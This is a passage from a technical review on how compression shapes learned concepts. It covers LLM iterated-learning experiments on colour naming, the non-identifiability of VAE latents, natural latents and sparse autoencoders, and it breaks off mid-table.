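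For the version with language models, Imel and Zaslavsky chose four that were among the best at naming colours in English: Gemini 2.0 and three open models, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (32 billion) and Gemma 3 (27 billion). The prompt gave six examples for each word, pairing colour values, presented as unexplained "features", with made-up labels such as Tovo and Feglu. The model then labelled all 330 chips, with its ten most recent answers in context, and a random sample of these labels became the examples for the next generation. The researchers repeated the human conditions with two to six words and added one with fourteen words for comparison with English.

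All four models turned random systems into more efficient and more human-like ones, mostly within about four generations. Gemini's chains covered the whole range of complexity found in the survey, while the other three models' chains finished at the simple end of it.

Efficiency alone is a weak test here, because a language with one word for all colours has zero complexity and zero accuracy and so lies exactly on the curve. A learner that forgets all distinctions will end up there. In a supplementary run with four smaller models, 19 of 20 chains ended with one word and the other kept two. The range of complexity and the resemblance to human languages are therefore more informative than closeness to the curve.

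Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that Gemini did better because it can learn from more examples in a prompt. With fourteen words, the model had to use 84 examples. They also tested whether the models could repeat the labels in their own prompts. With up to six words, all four scored about 80 per cent or better. With fourteen, only Gemini ever did, and only occasionally. A model that can't retrieve the examples will lose words from one generation to the next, which would push its system towards low complexity.

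This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The number of examples always rose with the number of words, and Gemini differs from the other models in many other ways. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer open models may well cover the full range.

Two controls support the claim that Gemini did more than group nearby numbers. In the first, a simple program gave each chip the label of the example with the closest red, green and blue values. With fourteen words, Gemini's systems were more efficient and more human-like than the program's, but the leading open models' systems were less similar than the program's to both human languages and the optimal systems. In the second, rotating Gemini's final systems around the hue circle made them significantly less efficient and less human-like. The results for the other models were less clear.

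Gemini may still have recognised the numbers as colours and used what it had learned about colour words. The models that were best at English naming all did poorly when the researchers described the chips in CIELAB coordinates, which match human colour perception more closely but are a less familiar way to write colours. The iterated experiment therefore used only red, green and blue values.

Another experiment used circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them. Gemini had trouble when it received the circles as pairs of numbers, but when it received pictures, its four categories became more compact over the generations. This suggests that Gemini has some general bias toward compact categories, but the researchers did not measure how efficient the circle categories were.

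### What the researchers put into the model

Researchers supply the bottleneck calculations with two inputs, how similar colours look and how often people need to mention them. Each input could account for part of the match with human categories.

To see how much perception explains, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues grouped 80 of the chips purely by their distance in CIELAB, making as many groups as each language had colour terms (*Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need*, 2018). They then calculated how many bits a listener would still lack about each colour after hearing its name. When they took the frequency of each colour from foreground objects in photographs, the averages for real languages and for the artificial groups correlated at 0.73. When they treated all colours as equally frequent, the correlation was not significant, although it reached 0.57 without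 the lightest and darkest chips. These figures compare how precisely languages name each colour, not where the boundaries fall, but they suggest that the shape of colour space explains a good part of the pattern.

The frequencies are a more serious worry, because the researchers in the main colour study estimated them from the names they set out to explain. For each language, they found the frequencies that would let its colour words carry the most information, then averaged these across languages. Holding back a fifth of the languages prevents the estimate from fitting those languages, but does not remove from it the patterns that all human languages share.

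Some independent evidence supports the estimate. In theory, the colours people mention most should have the most precise names. The frequencies from photographs fit this prediction well (a correlation of 0.83), but those derived from the CIELAB groups fit it poorly (0.32). People's needs therefore seem to shape colour names in ways that perception alone does not explain. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) report in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* that frequencies from English text work as well as those estimated from naming data. In the container study, the results were similar when every container was equally frequent, though the fit was worse.

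Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik also point out that if speakers always use the same word for a given meaning, complexity depends only on how often they use each word. The shape of the categories makes no difference, which is why "red" and "blue" had the same complexity as "light" and "dark" in the four-chip example. Compact categories must therefore be efficient because of the accuracy term, which depends on the similarities that the researchers supplied. A system that used different similarities could compress colours just as efficiently into quite different categories. Outside colour, some researchers using other similarities and another measure of compression find that human categories look inefficient.

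The frequencies can matter just as much. Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld studied convexity, a property that many researchers attribute to human categories. A category is convex if everything between two of its members also belongs to it. They measured how convex each naming system was and how close it came to the optimum. For colour names, the correlation between the two was only 0.298.

They then built artificial worlds of eleven things in a row. When all the meanings were equally frequent, convexity and efficiency correlated at 0.934. When two meanings at opposite ends made up 91 per cent of what speakers needed to say, the correlation fell to 0.288. In another world, those two frequent meanings were identical but still sat at opposite ends of the row. The correlation was then −0.946, because an efficient code gives identical meanings the same word, which leaves a gap in the middle of the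 category. Whether compression favours convex categories therefore depends on what speakers need to say.

### How naming systems become efficient

If many efficient systems are unlike any human language, efficiency alone can't explain why people use the ones they do. Carlsson and colleagues simulated one possible explanation, a combination of learning and communication. In each generation, a small neural network learned colour names from 300 examples produced by the previous generation. It then played a naming game with a second network, and both earned more reward the closer the listener's guess was to the right colour. After the game, the first network produced the examples for the next generation.

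With learning alone, the systems became too simple, and about 6 per cent ended with one word for everything. With communication alone, they tended to be more complex, and some were well beyond the range of the survey languages. With both pressures, the systems ended in the human range, with a median inefficiency of 0.07 bits. The researchers also started the process from 302 of the random systems that were efficient but unlike any human language. Their average dissimilarity to the closest human language fell from 0.38 to 0.25, and their efficiency rose slightly.

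The combination also helps with the one case in which the bottleneck model clearly fails. The optimal three-word system differs from the ones people use. Most of the simulated three-word systems resembled the human ones, and a smaller group resembled the optimum. Human languages may have arrived at a good solution that is easier to reach than the best one.

These simulations used CIELAB distances for the rewards and the naming-based frequencies to choose colours, so they depend on both of the inputs in question. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe most explanations of this kind as "how-possibly" explanations, which identify a process that could have produced the pattern without establishing that it did.

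A rival explanation is that people prefer convex categories because they are easier to learn. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik had earlier trained neural networks on artificial colour systems and found that the more convex systems were easier to learn. Convexity may be necessary for a human-like system, but a test by Carlsson and colleagues showed that it isn't sufficient. They divided the colour chart into vertical stripes by hue, ignoring lightness. The stripes were highly convex, and the networks learned them as well as they learned human systems, but the stripes were much less efficient and did not look like human colour terms.

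Researchers still disagree about whether efficiency or convexity better explains human colour naming. Koshevoy and Szymanik found that convexity is a better predictor of how close a system is to optimal than either complexity or accuracy alone. Imel and Zaslavsky found that efficiency is better than convexity at distinguishing real colour systems from altered ones, and that convexity adds little.

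Communication can make categories less human-like. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) found in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* that networks playing a colour game reached the same range of efficiency as human languages. This depended on the networks using separate words instead of continuous signals. Carlsson and colleagues note that the resulting categories still differed somewhat from human ones.

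Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, began with networks that had learned colour names from English speakers. After further training on a game with a single partner, the networks communicated better, but their categories often became highly non-convex, apparently because each pair developed its own conventions. Networks that spoke to 5 or 30 listeners developed more convex categories. The most human-like vocabularies came from networks that had many listeners and were also trained on extra examples of rare colour words.

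## Why good reconstruction does not determine the units

A colour-naming system gives each chip one word, so two systems can differ only in how they group the chips. Most neural networks instead represent each item as a list of continuous numbers. Two networks can store the same information about every item, using the same number of bits, even though their individual numbers stand for different things.

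### Autoencoders and the β-VAE

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns an item, such as a picture, into a short list of numbers called latents, and the decoder rebuilds the item from them. Training reduces the difference between the item and its reconstruction. Each latent is a unit, and researchers hope that it will represent a single property, such as size or brightness. They call latents that do this disentangled.

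A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds noise. For each picture x, the encoder gives every latent a mean and a variance, and the decoder receives random draws z from the resulting distribution q(z|x). The designer also fixes a prior p(z), which describes the latents before anyone has seen a picture. It is usually a standard Gaussian, in which each latent has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of the others. The β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues proposed in 2017, maximises

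E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)), averaged over the pictures.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the encoder's distribution from the prior, which is roughly the number of bits needed to send the noisy latents to a receiver who knows only the prior. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary VAE, and a larger β penalizes each bit more heavily, so the formula is a version of the rate–distortion trade-off. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, split the average KL term into the mutual information I(x;z) and the divergence of the latents' overall distribution from the prior. A larger β therefore limits the information in the latents and also pushes them towards independence.

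### Rotating two properties by 45 degrees

Suppose every picture shows a disc whose size s and brightness b vary independently, each as a standard Gaussian. One autoencoder stores s and b. Another stores

u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2.

Both u and v have variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so u and v have the same joint distribution as s and b. The second decoder can recover s as (u + v)/√2 and b as (u − v)/√2, and draw the same disc. Both models give every picture the same probability, and therefore the same code length.

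Yet raising u by 1 makes the disc 0.71 units larger and 0.71 units brighter, while raising v makes it larger and dimmer. Each new latent carries half a bit of information about size and half a bit about brightness. A person could probably learn to describe u, so it may well be interpretable, but it matches neither size nor brightness, the concepts people would use for the disc.

Any other angle would work equally well, because the density of the two Gaussians depends only on the distance from the centre. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) proves the general version. If the prior is unchanged by rotation, then rotating the latents and undoing the rotation in the decoder changes neither the probability of the data nor the ideal VAE objective.

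Including the decoder's size in the code length need not favor the unrotated version. The decoder for the rotated version must also undo the rotation, but a neural network can absorb that step into its first layer of weights without getting any larger.

### The impossibility theorem

The disc example relies on size and brightness being Gaussian. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, their joint distribution would fill a square, and a 45-degree rotation would turn it into a diamond. Independent component analysis (ICA), which searches for statistically independent sources, can use such differences in shape to recover linearly mixed sources, as long as no more than one is Gaussian. Locatello and colleagues proved that these differences are not enough to recover the sources when the decoder can be any nonlinear function.

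Their theorem covers any two or more latents z that are independent, so that p(z) = Π p(zᵢ). For any such z there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f with two properties:

- f(z) has the same distribution as z;
- almost everywhere, every component of f(z) depends on every component of z.

In the proof, f first replaces each latent with its percentile, which makes it uniform, and then converts the percentile into the matching value of a standard Gaussian. Next, it rotates the Gaussians so that every new axis mixes all the old ones. Finally, it reverses the first two conversions, which restores the original distribution. For example, a disc at the 84th percentile for size and the 50th for brightness has Gaussian values of about 1 and 0. A 45-degree rotation turns these into 0.71 and 0.71, and converting back gives the 76th percentile on both new latents.

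For any decoder that takes z as input, another decoder can take f(z), undo f, and produce exactly the same pictures. A learner trained only on pictures cannot determine which of the two decoders generated them, however many pictures it is given. Hyvärinen and Pajunen reached a similar result for nonlinear ICA in 1999.

The theorem does not rule out success in practice. Locatello and colleagues concluded that success requires a learner biased towards certain solutions and data for which those solutions are correct.

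### More than 12,000 models

To test whether the usual methods had suitable biases, Locatello and colleagues trained six variants of the VAE on seven sets of images. Two variants, including the β-VAE, limit how much information the latents carry, and the other four add explicit penalties for dependence between latents. They trained each variant with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, using the same network architecture throughout.

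They scored every model on six measures of disentanglement. For each true property of the images, the mutual information gap takes the two latents that carry the most information about it and divides the difference between those two amounts by the property's entropy. The rotated disc model scores 0, because both latents carry half a bit about each property. Another measure, the BetaVAE score, holds one property constant across a batch of images and tests whether a simple classifier can tell from the latents which property it was.

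On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41 per cent. In many cases, a run with a poor setting and a lucky seed scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

Nor did the researchers find a way to pick out the good models without labels. Reconstruction error and the value of the VAE objective had no consistent relationship with disentanglement. They also tried choosing settings by their scores on one data set and using them elsewhere:

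| Where the chosen setting was tested | Trials in which it did at least as well as a random model |
|---|---|
| Same data set, same measure, new seed | 80.7% |
| Different data set, same measure | 59.3% |
| Different data set, different measure | 54.9% |

The measures add to the difficulty. Five of the six tended to agree, but how closely depended on the data set. The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reports systematic differences between the measures. All six compare latents with the properties the data sets' makers chose to vary, so a latent that matched a different human concept would not raise the score.

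### Why β-VAEs sometimes succeed anyway

β-VAEs often learn better axes than chance would produce, even though rotation makes no difference to the ideal objective. Rolínek and colleagues traced this to a shortcut in the usual implementation, where the noise that the encoder adds is uncorrelated across latents. Programmers probably adopted this shortcut because it simplifies the calculation, but it makes rotation affect the objective in practice.

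Their example is a decoder that turns two latents, x and y, into the three outputs 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. Noise in the latents with variances σₓ² and σᵧ² produces an expected squared error of 50σₓ² + 3σᵧ². The encoder's limited precision fixes the product of the two variances. If that product is 1, the smallest possible error is 24.5, which the encoder achieves by storing x precisely and y roughly. After a 45-degree rotation, the two latents affect the error almost equally, with coefficients of 30.5 and 22.5. Storing one more precisely then helps little, and the smallest possible error rises to 52.4.

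Training therefore pushes the implemented VAE toward latents whose effects on the picture are orthogonal (unrelated) and differ in strength. This resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. But this pressure doesn't depend on which concepts people use. If size and brightness had orthogonal effects of equal strength on the pixels, every rotation of the two latents would still give the same error.

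*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) tested the explanation by replacing the separate noise with a more flexible distribution while keeping the pressure towards independence. Rolínek and colleagues had earlier run a similar comparison by allowing correlated noise.

| Experiment | Score | Separate noise | Flexible or correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
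| Rolínek and colleagues, simple shapes | Disentanglement, adapted from the information gap | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Simon and colleagues, simple shapes | Mutual information gap | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Simon and colleagues, coloured 3D scenes | Mutual information gap | 0.23 | 0.06 |

Scores fell by more than half each time, which is good evidence that the noise matters. Even with separate noise, the scores were far below the maximum of 1.

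### Assumptions that single out the axes

Simon and colleagues also turned orthogonal effects into an explicit assumption. If f is the function that generates the picture, they require

(∂f/∂zᵢ) · (∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0 for every pair of different latents,

so that small changes in two latents alter the picture in unrelated ways. They add a technical condition that rules out effects belonging to several latents jointly and to none of them alone. If the latents are also independent and at most one is Gaussian, the latents are identifiable: the data determine them, apart from their order and the scale on which each is measured.

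For latents that are not independent, the condition that every combination of values is possible can determine the units instead. Simon and colleagues illustrate this with the position of a ball on a rectangular field. Distance and direction from the centre have orthogonal effects, and so do the coordinates x and y. But the corners are further from the centre than the sides, so some distances occur only in some directions, while every x can occur with every y. The condition therefore selects x and y. If the ball only appeared in a fan-shaped area, the condition would select distance and angle instead, so the range of the data helps determine the units.

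Simon and colleagues tested the theory on 720 models trained on artificial data that satisfied its assumptions. Models without the orthogonality constraint fitted the data equally well but consistently failed to recover the latents. Models with the constraint did much better, often recovering them almost perfectly. Simon and colleagues present this as a challenge to the impossibility theorem, but it seems more accurate to call orthogonality one of the biases that the theorem shows a learner needs. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) also derives identifiability from how latents act on the data, whatever their distribution, but its results sometimes identify only groups of latents, not single ones.

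It is much less clear that human concepts satisfy such conditions. People describe a rectangle by its width and height, but also by its size and how elongated it is. A method that returns only one of these pairs as latents will miss the other.

The shape of the latent distribution can also single out the axes. *Kinks vs. Smoothness* (Manring and Huang, 2026) uses the Laplace distribution, whose density has a sharp peak. With two such latents, the joint density has creases along both axes. The paper allows only real analytic decoders, which are too smooth to create or remove a crease, so any alternative set of latents must have its creases in the same places. A Gaussian has no creases, so this argument cannot identify its axes. The guarantee is weaker in practice because, on a bounded range, a smooth network can approximate the functions the proof excludes to any accuracy. Sparsity, where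 most latents are inactive for most items, is another departure from the Gaussian that can help.

Discrete latents remove the continuous rotations but not every ambiguity. If things fall into four equally common groups (sea animals, land animals, sea tools and land tools), the questions "animal or tool?" and "sea or land?" identify the group in two bits. Replacing "sea or land?" with the stranger question "is it either a sea animal or a land tool?" works equally well. The two answers are independent in either case, so the statistics don't favour the human pair of questions. Unequal frequencies can remove this ambiguity. If 70 per cent of the things were animals, and 60 per cent of both animals and tools came from the sea, the answers to the human questions would still be independent, but the answer to the stranger question would depend on whether the thing was an animal.

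A little extra information can achieve the same thing. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) describes the main remedy as an additional observed variable, such as a time, a segment label or an experimental condition. Suppose the disc pictures come in two batches, and brightness has a standard deviation of 2 in the second batch instead of 1. In that batch, u and v have a correlation of −0.6, so only the original axes are independent in both batches. The batch label doesn't give the size or brightness of any disc, but it is enough to rule out the rotation. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) uses a similar label that records which trajectories came from the same physical system.

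### Equal predictions and different representations

Language models are trained to predict rather than reconstruct, but prediction doesn't determine the units either. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) studies a family of models that includes GPT-style language models. These models represent the input as a vector f(x) and each possible answer as a vector g(y), and give each answer a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). If two such models make identical predictions and their vectors use all the available dimensions, an invertible linear map turns one model's representations into the other's. That map can be a rotation, so identical predictions don't guarantee that the models have the same individual axes.

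Nearly identical predictions guarantee much less about how similar two models' representations are than identical predictions do. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models that arrange the answer vectors differently, so that "dog" might sit beside "wolf" in one and beside "teapot" in the other. As the answer vectors are lengthened, both models assign nearly all probability to the same answers and the KL divergence between their predictions approaches zero, but the arrangements stay as different as before. They found a similar effect in some image classifiers that performed about equally well. They also defined a stricter distance between predictions, and models that are close by this measure have similar representations. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure.

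*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) reports a more optimistic result, that next-token prediction can identify the latent concepts behind a text. The result applies only to a model's last layer, and it depends on an assumption that is hard to verify, roughly that the probabilities of the concepts change slowly from one token to another.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

These results treat the data as a given distribution. The researcher John Wentworth has proposed that the physical world itself restricts which summaries are worth learning. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides this idea into three claims:

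- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, a short summary holds all the information that matters far away.
- **Human compatibility.** These summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence.** Many different kinds of learner arrive at approximately the same summaries.

Machines could converge on summaries that people do not use, so convergence does not guarantee human compatibility. As with colour names, a model trained on human writing may agree with people only because it learned from their usage, so its agreement is weak evidence that the structure of the world leads to those concepts.

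In *Natural Abstractions*, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan give the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse needs to track the cat's position and direction, but not the movement of each hair, because noise soon hides such small effects. Other animals with other goals would also have reason to track the cat's position. The argument is plausible, but it explains which information learners keep better than it explains how they divide that information up. In another of the paper's examples, one system might track a gear's speed and temperature, while another tracks only a weighted sum of the two. Changing the weights gives a continuous range of summaries, much like the rotations of the disc. The hypothesis therefore also needs the claim that learners use a roughly discrete set of abstractions. Jenner and colleagues describe the evidence on whether different neural networks learn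 the same features as mixed.

Jenner and colleagues also criticised the theory because its definitions depend on how someone divides the world into variables. Wentworth replied that physics already supplies a division, since nearby things interact and no sensible observer would blend five distant patches of space into one variable. One of the critics was not convinced, because physicists often describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it, and the centre of mass blends the positions of all the particles.

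Wentworth accepted several of the other criticisms, agreeing that the theorems of the time dealt with infinitely large systems and ignored how a learner encodes an abstraction, and that several key claims lacked theoretical support. Wentworth answered the complaint that there had been few experiments by saying that the aim was to find the right answers quickly rather than to build an impressive case, and that experiments were worth running to the extent that they served that aim. Wentworth had already run some fairly simple checks on small image networks.

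### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, removed the need for infinite systems. They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, when two conditions hold.

**Mediation** means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent Λ: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

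**Redundancy** means that either observable alone is enough to work out the latent Λ to within a small error: H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε, where H(Λ | Xᵢ) is the entropy of Λ that remains once Xᵢ is known.

A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. In a container of gas at equilibrium, the temperature is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated regions. Measuring either region reveals the temperature, and once it is known, the detailed state of one region provides almost no further information about the other.

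The main theorem is that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. If Λ mediates with error ε₁ and Λ′ is redundant with error ε₂, then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂.

Λ contains all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. Λ′ can be determined from either variable alone, so it is part of that shared information, and Λ must contain it.

Wentworth and Lorell require both learners to explain fully how the observables are related, so Bob's latent has to mediate between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's latent is natural, it is therefore a function of Bob's. No weaker condition would guarantee this. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ accounts for everything it shares with X₂, or he could use X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in either case, it has to be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

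A natural latent is also the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains it. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect that a system which has to compress one thing through a narrow channel to predict another will tend to represent the natural latent, if there is one. This is an intuition they have not proved.

### The bias of a coin

Wentworth and Lorell use the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000 and records whether heads or tails came up more often in each. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias mediates exactly between them. The majority result is nearly redundant, because the two batches usually have the same majority. They have much chance of disagreeing only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. On average, knowing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the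 majority in the other, compared with 1 bit without it.

The theorem then gives a limit of 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Any learner whose latent explains the connection between the batches can work out the majority result almost perfectly, whether the latent stores the bias, the odds or something more complex.

The majority result is not a natural latent, because it does not mediate between the batches. A coin that usually lands heads might have a bias of 0.55 or 0.95, and the first batch helps predict the second by indicating which is more likely. The bias comes closer to being a natural latent, but either batch gives only a good estimate of it, not an exact value, so it must be rounded to count as redundant. Coarser rounding makes the rounded bias easier to recover from one batch but leaves more of the connection between the batches unexplained.

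### What the theorem leaves open about human concepts

Many pairs of observables have no useful natural latent. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be yes or no, that agree 90 per cent of the time. The only latent that can be worked out with certainty from either fact alone is a constant, which does not explain why they agree. If X₁ is used as the latent, someone who sees only X₂ is left with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, almost half of the one bit it contains. Everyday concepts may often have the same problem. Nobody can tell from a single atom that it belongs to a dog, so "dog" can be redundant only across larger pieces, and the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on the pieces.

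Some natural latents are uninteresting, and few people would call them concepts. For example, if the same random number is printed on both halves of a cloakroom ticket, and the halves have nothing else in common, the number is a perfect natural latent. It satisfies both conditions as well as temperature does.

Translating one learner's latent into another's also does not require the two to match. Suppose Alice is an AI model and Bob is a person who remembers everything about X₁ but has never noticed what it shares with X₂. Bob's latent mediates, so Alice's natural latent is a function of what Bob remembers. He has enough information to work out the concept but has not yet formed it. Even when both learners have natural latents, the theorem guarantees only that each latent can be calculated from the other. If the shared information consists of two numbers, Alice may store them separately while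 Bob stores their sum and difference, just as the disc's size and brightness could be rotated into each other.

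## Sparse dictionaries: when sparsity singles out units

A preference for sparse codes, in which most units are inactive for most items, can sometimes distinguish size and brightness from their 45-degree mixtures, which reconstruct the data equally well. Suppose each item has only one of the two properties, so that its code is (1, 0) or (0, 1). A 45-degree rotation turns (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71), which has two active units instead of one. If training penalises the sum of a code's absolute values, the penalty is 1 for the original code and 1.41 for the rotated one, so training favours the original axes.

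### Edges from photographs

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, applied this idea to photographs. They described each small patch of an image, I, as a weighted sum of patterns φᵢ, and searched for the patterns and weights aᵢ that minimised

Σ [I − Σ aᵢφᵢ]² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ).

The first part is the squared reconstruction error, summed over the pixels. The second penalizes weights that differ from zero, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and σ is a fixed scale. Three versions of the penalty function S, including |x| and log(1 + x²), gave similar results. For each patch, the algorithm found the weights that minimized the sum of the two parts, given the current patterns. After every 100 patches, it adjusted the patterns to reduce the remaining error.

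They trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest. Nearly all the patterns became something like a short edge, each with its own position, orientation and scale, although nothing in the formula refers to edges. The patterns resembled the responses of simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals. The code also became shorter, with an average entropy of 4.0 bits per weight, compared with 4.6 bits for random patterns, at an error of 10 per cent of the image variance.

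Principal component analysis, by contrast, produced patterns that spread across the whole patch. It uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, which contain little information about lines and edges. Its patterns looked the same when Olshausen and Field scrambled the images to destroy the edges but keep those correlations. They also built artificial images from known components, such as single pixels, stripes and overlapping wave-like patches, and their sparse method recovered the components each time.

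So sparsity can determine particular units when reconstruction alone does not. But a unit might be a faint edge at 30 degrees in the lower left of an image patch, and few people have a concept of that. These units match neurons much better than they match anything people talk about.

### More features than dimensions

A patch of 256 pixels has more dimensions than there were patterns to learn. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, later studied the opposite case, where the code has more elements than the data have dimensions. Language models probably need something similar, because a layer of a few thousand numbers has to represent far more properties of text than that. Researchers call a property that a network represents a "feature", and storing more features than dimensions "superposition".

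Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in very small networks. In the notation of *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), the network squeezes the feature values f into a shorter list x and then tries to recover them:

x = Wf, f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Elhage and colleagues gave one such network five features of differing importance and only two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, in the shape of a pentagon.

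The pentagon works because the features are rarely active together. If one feature has the value 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions, and −0.81 along the other two. A bias of −0.31 followed by the ReLU removes all four false readings but shrinks the true one to 0.69. If two features that are not neighbours are active together, the reading is 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for the feature between them. After the bias and the ReLU, the network gives a positive output for the absent feature and zero for both present ones. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* treats this interference as the distortion that comes with extra capacity in a lossy code.

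Features stored this way interfere less in larger spaces. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. How much a network can store this way also depends on how it reads the features back. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that a single linear readout that works for every combination of active features needs a width that grows nearly with the square of how many are active at once. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation can work with a width roughly proportional to that number.

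Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. Superposition would explain this, but as Shi and colleagues point out, the mixing doesn't prove superposition. Features at right angles to each other also produce mixed neurons if their directions are rotated away from the neurons' axes, just as the rotated disc model mixed size with brightness.

### The sparse autoencoder

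A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition. It takes the activations x of one layer of a trained model, and its encoder computes a much longer list

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc).

The decoder then rebuilds the activations as

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is a dictionary entry, a direction in the model's activation space, and zⱼ is the amount of entry j in the reconstruction. Training minimises

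‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ,

averaged over many activations. This is close to Olshausen and Field's formula, but an SAE's encoder computes the weights in a single step instead of searching for them afresh each time. The number of entries that are active for an input is its L0. A dictionary might have 32 times as many entries as the layer has dimensions and an L0 of 100.

Newer designs control L0 more directly. TopK keeps the k largest values for each input and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch, so some inputs can use more entries than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of different sizes.

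Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, give a theoretical reason to expect sparse dictionaries to work. Under certain assumptions, networks trained to classify represent the hidden variables behind their data linearly. Results on compressed sensing then give conditions under which a sparse list of values can be recovered from a shorter list of linear mixtures of them. Neither step guarantees that people will understand the recovered values, so that needs a separate test.

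Klindt and colleagues describe two early tests on word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. In the word intrusion task, people see several words that score highly on one unit, along with one that doesn't belong, and try to pick out the intruder. Murphy and colleagues (2012) found that people's precision rose from 46 per cent with dense codes to 92 per cent with sparse ones. Faruqui and colleagues (2015) found a smaller rise in accuracy, from 57 to 71 per cent. Murphy's two codes were about equally good at predicting human behaviour and brain scans, so sparsity seems to have made the individual units easier to describe without making the code as a whole more informative about people.

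### When sparser is not shorter

A dictionary with more entries can usually reach the same error with fewer of them active, so it is tempting to treat the sparsest code as the best one. But each active entry then takes more bits to identify. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, estimate the cost of one activation vector as at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits,

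where D is the number of dictionary entries and B is the number of bits for each active value. They apply this to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with B = 7.

| Code for one token's activations | Active values | Dictionary entries | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| The raw activations | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| One entry for every possible 128-token text | 1 | 50,257^128 | 2,006 |

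They give 13,993 bits for the last row, but this multiplies 7 by 1,999, while their formula adds the two. The SAE has the shortest code either way. The comparison somewhat favours the SAE, because its code reproduces only 93 per cent of the variance, while the other two codes are exact.

The formula also leaves out the dictionary because the sender transmits it only once. This is reasonable for the SAE, whose dictionary takes about 134 million bits at 7 bits per number. The SAE saves that many bits over raw activations after about 34,000 tokens. The dictionary in the last row, however, would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Counting the dictionary makes this extreme solution look much worse, as with the whole-word lexicon in the text example.

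To choose between dictionaries, Ayonrinde and colleagues set a maximum error, train SAEs of different sizes that meet it, and round the active values as coarsely as the error allows. They then add up the entropy of each unit's values and choose the SAE with the smallest total, which gives the shortest code. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, narrow dictionaries with many active entries learned small fragments of digits, and very wide, sparse ones learned entries that looked like whole digits from the data. The shortest code came from a dictionary in between, whose entries resembled pen strokes that several digits could share. This is encouraging because people naturally describe handwriting in strokes, but the result comes from one simple data set and relies on judging the entries by eye.

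Sparsity and code length can also give different results for a single unit. Suppose trees and sidewalks each appear in 10 per cent of pictures. One dictionary has an entry for each. Another has three entries that never occur together: a tree alone, a sidewalk alone, and a tree beside a sidewalk. Both dictionaries describe every picture equally well.

| How often both appear | Code | Average L0 | Bits |
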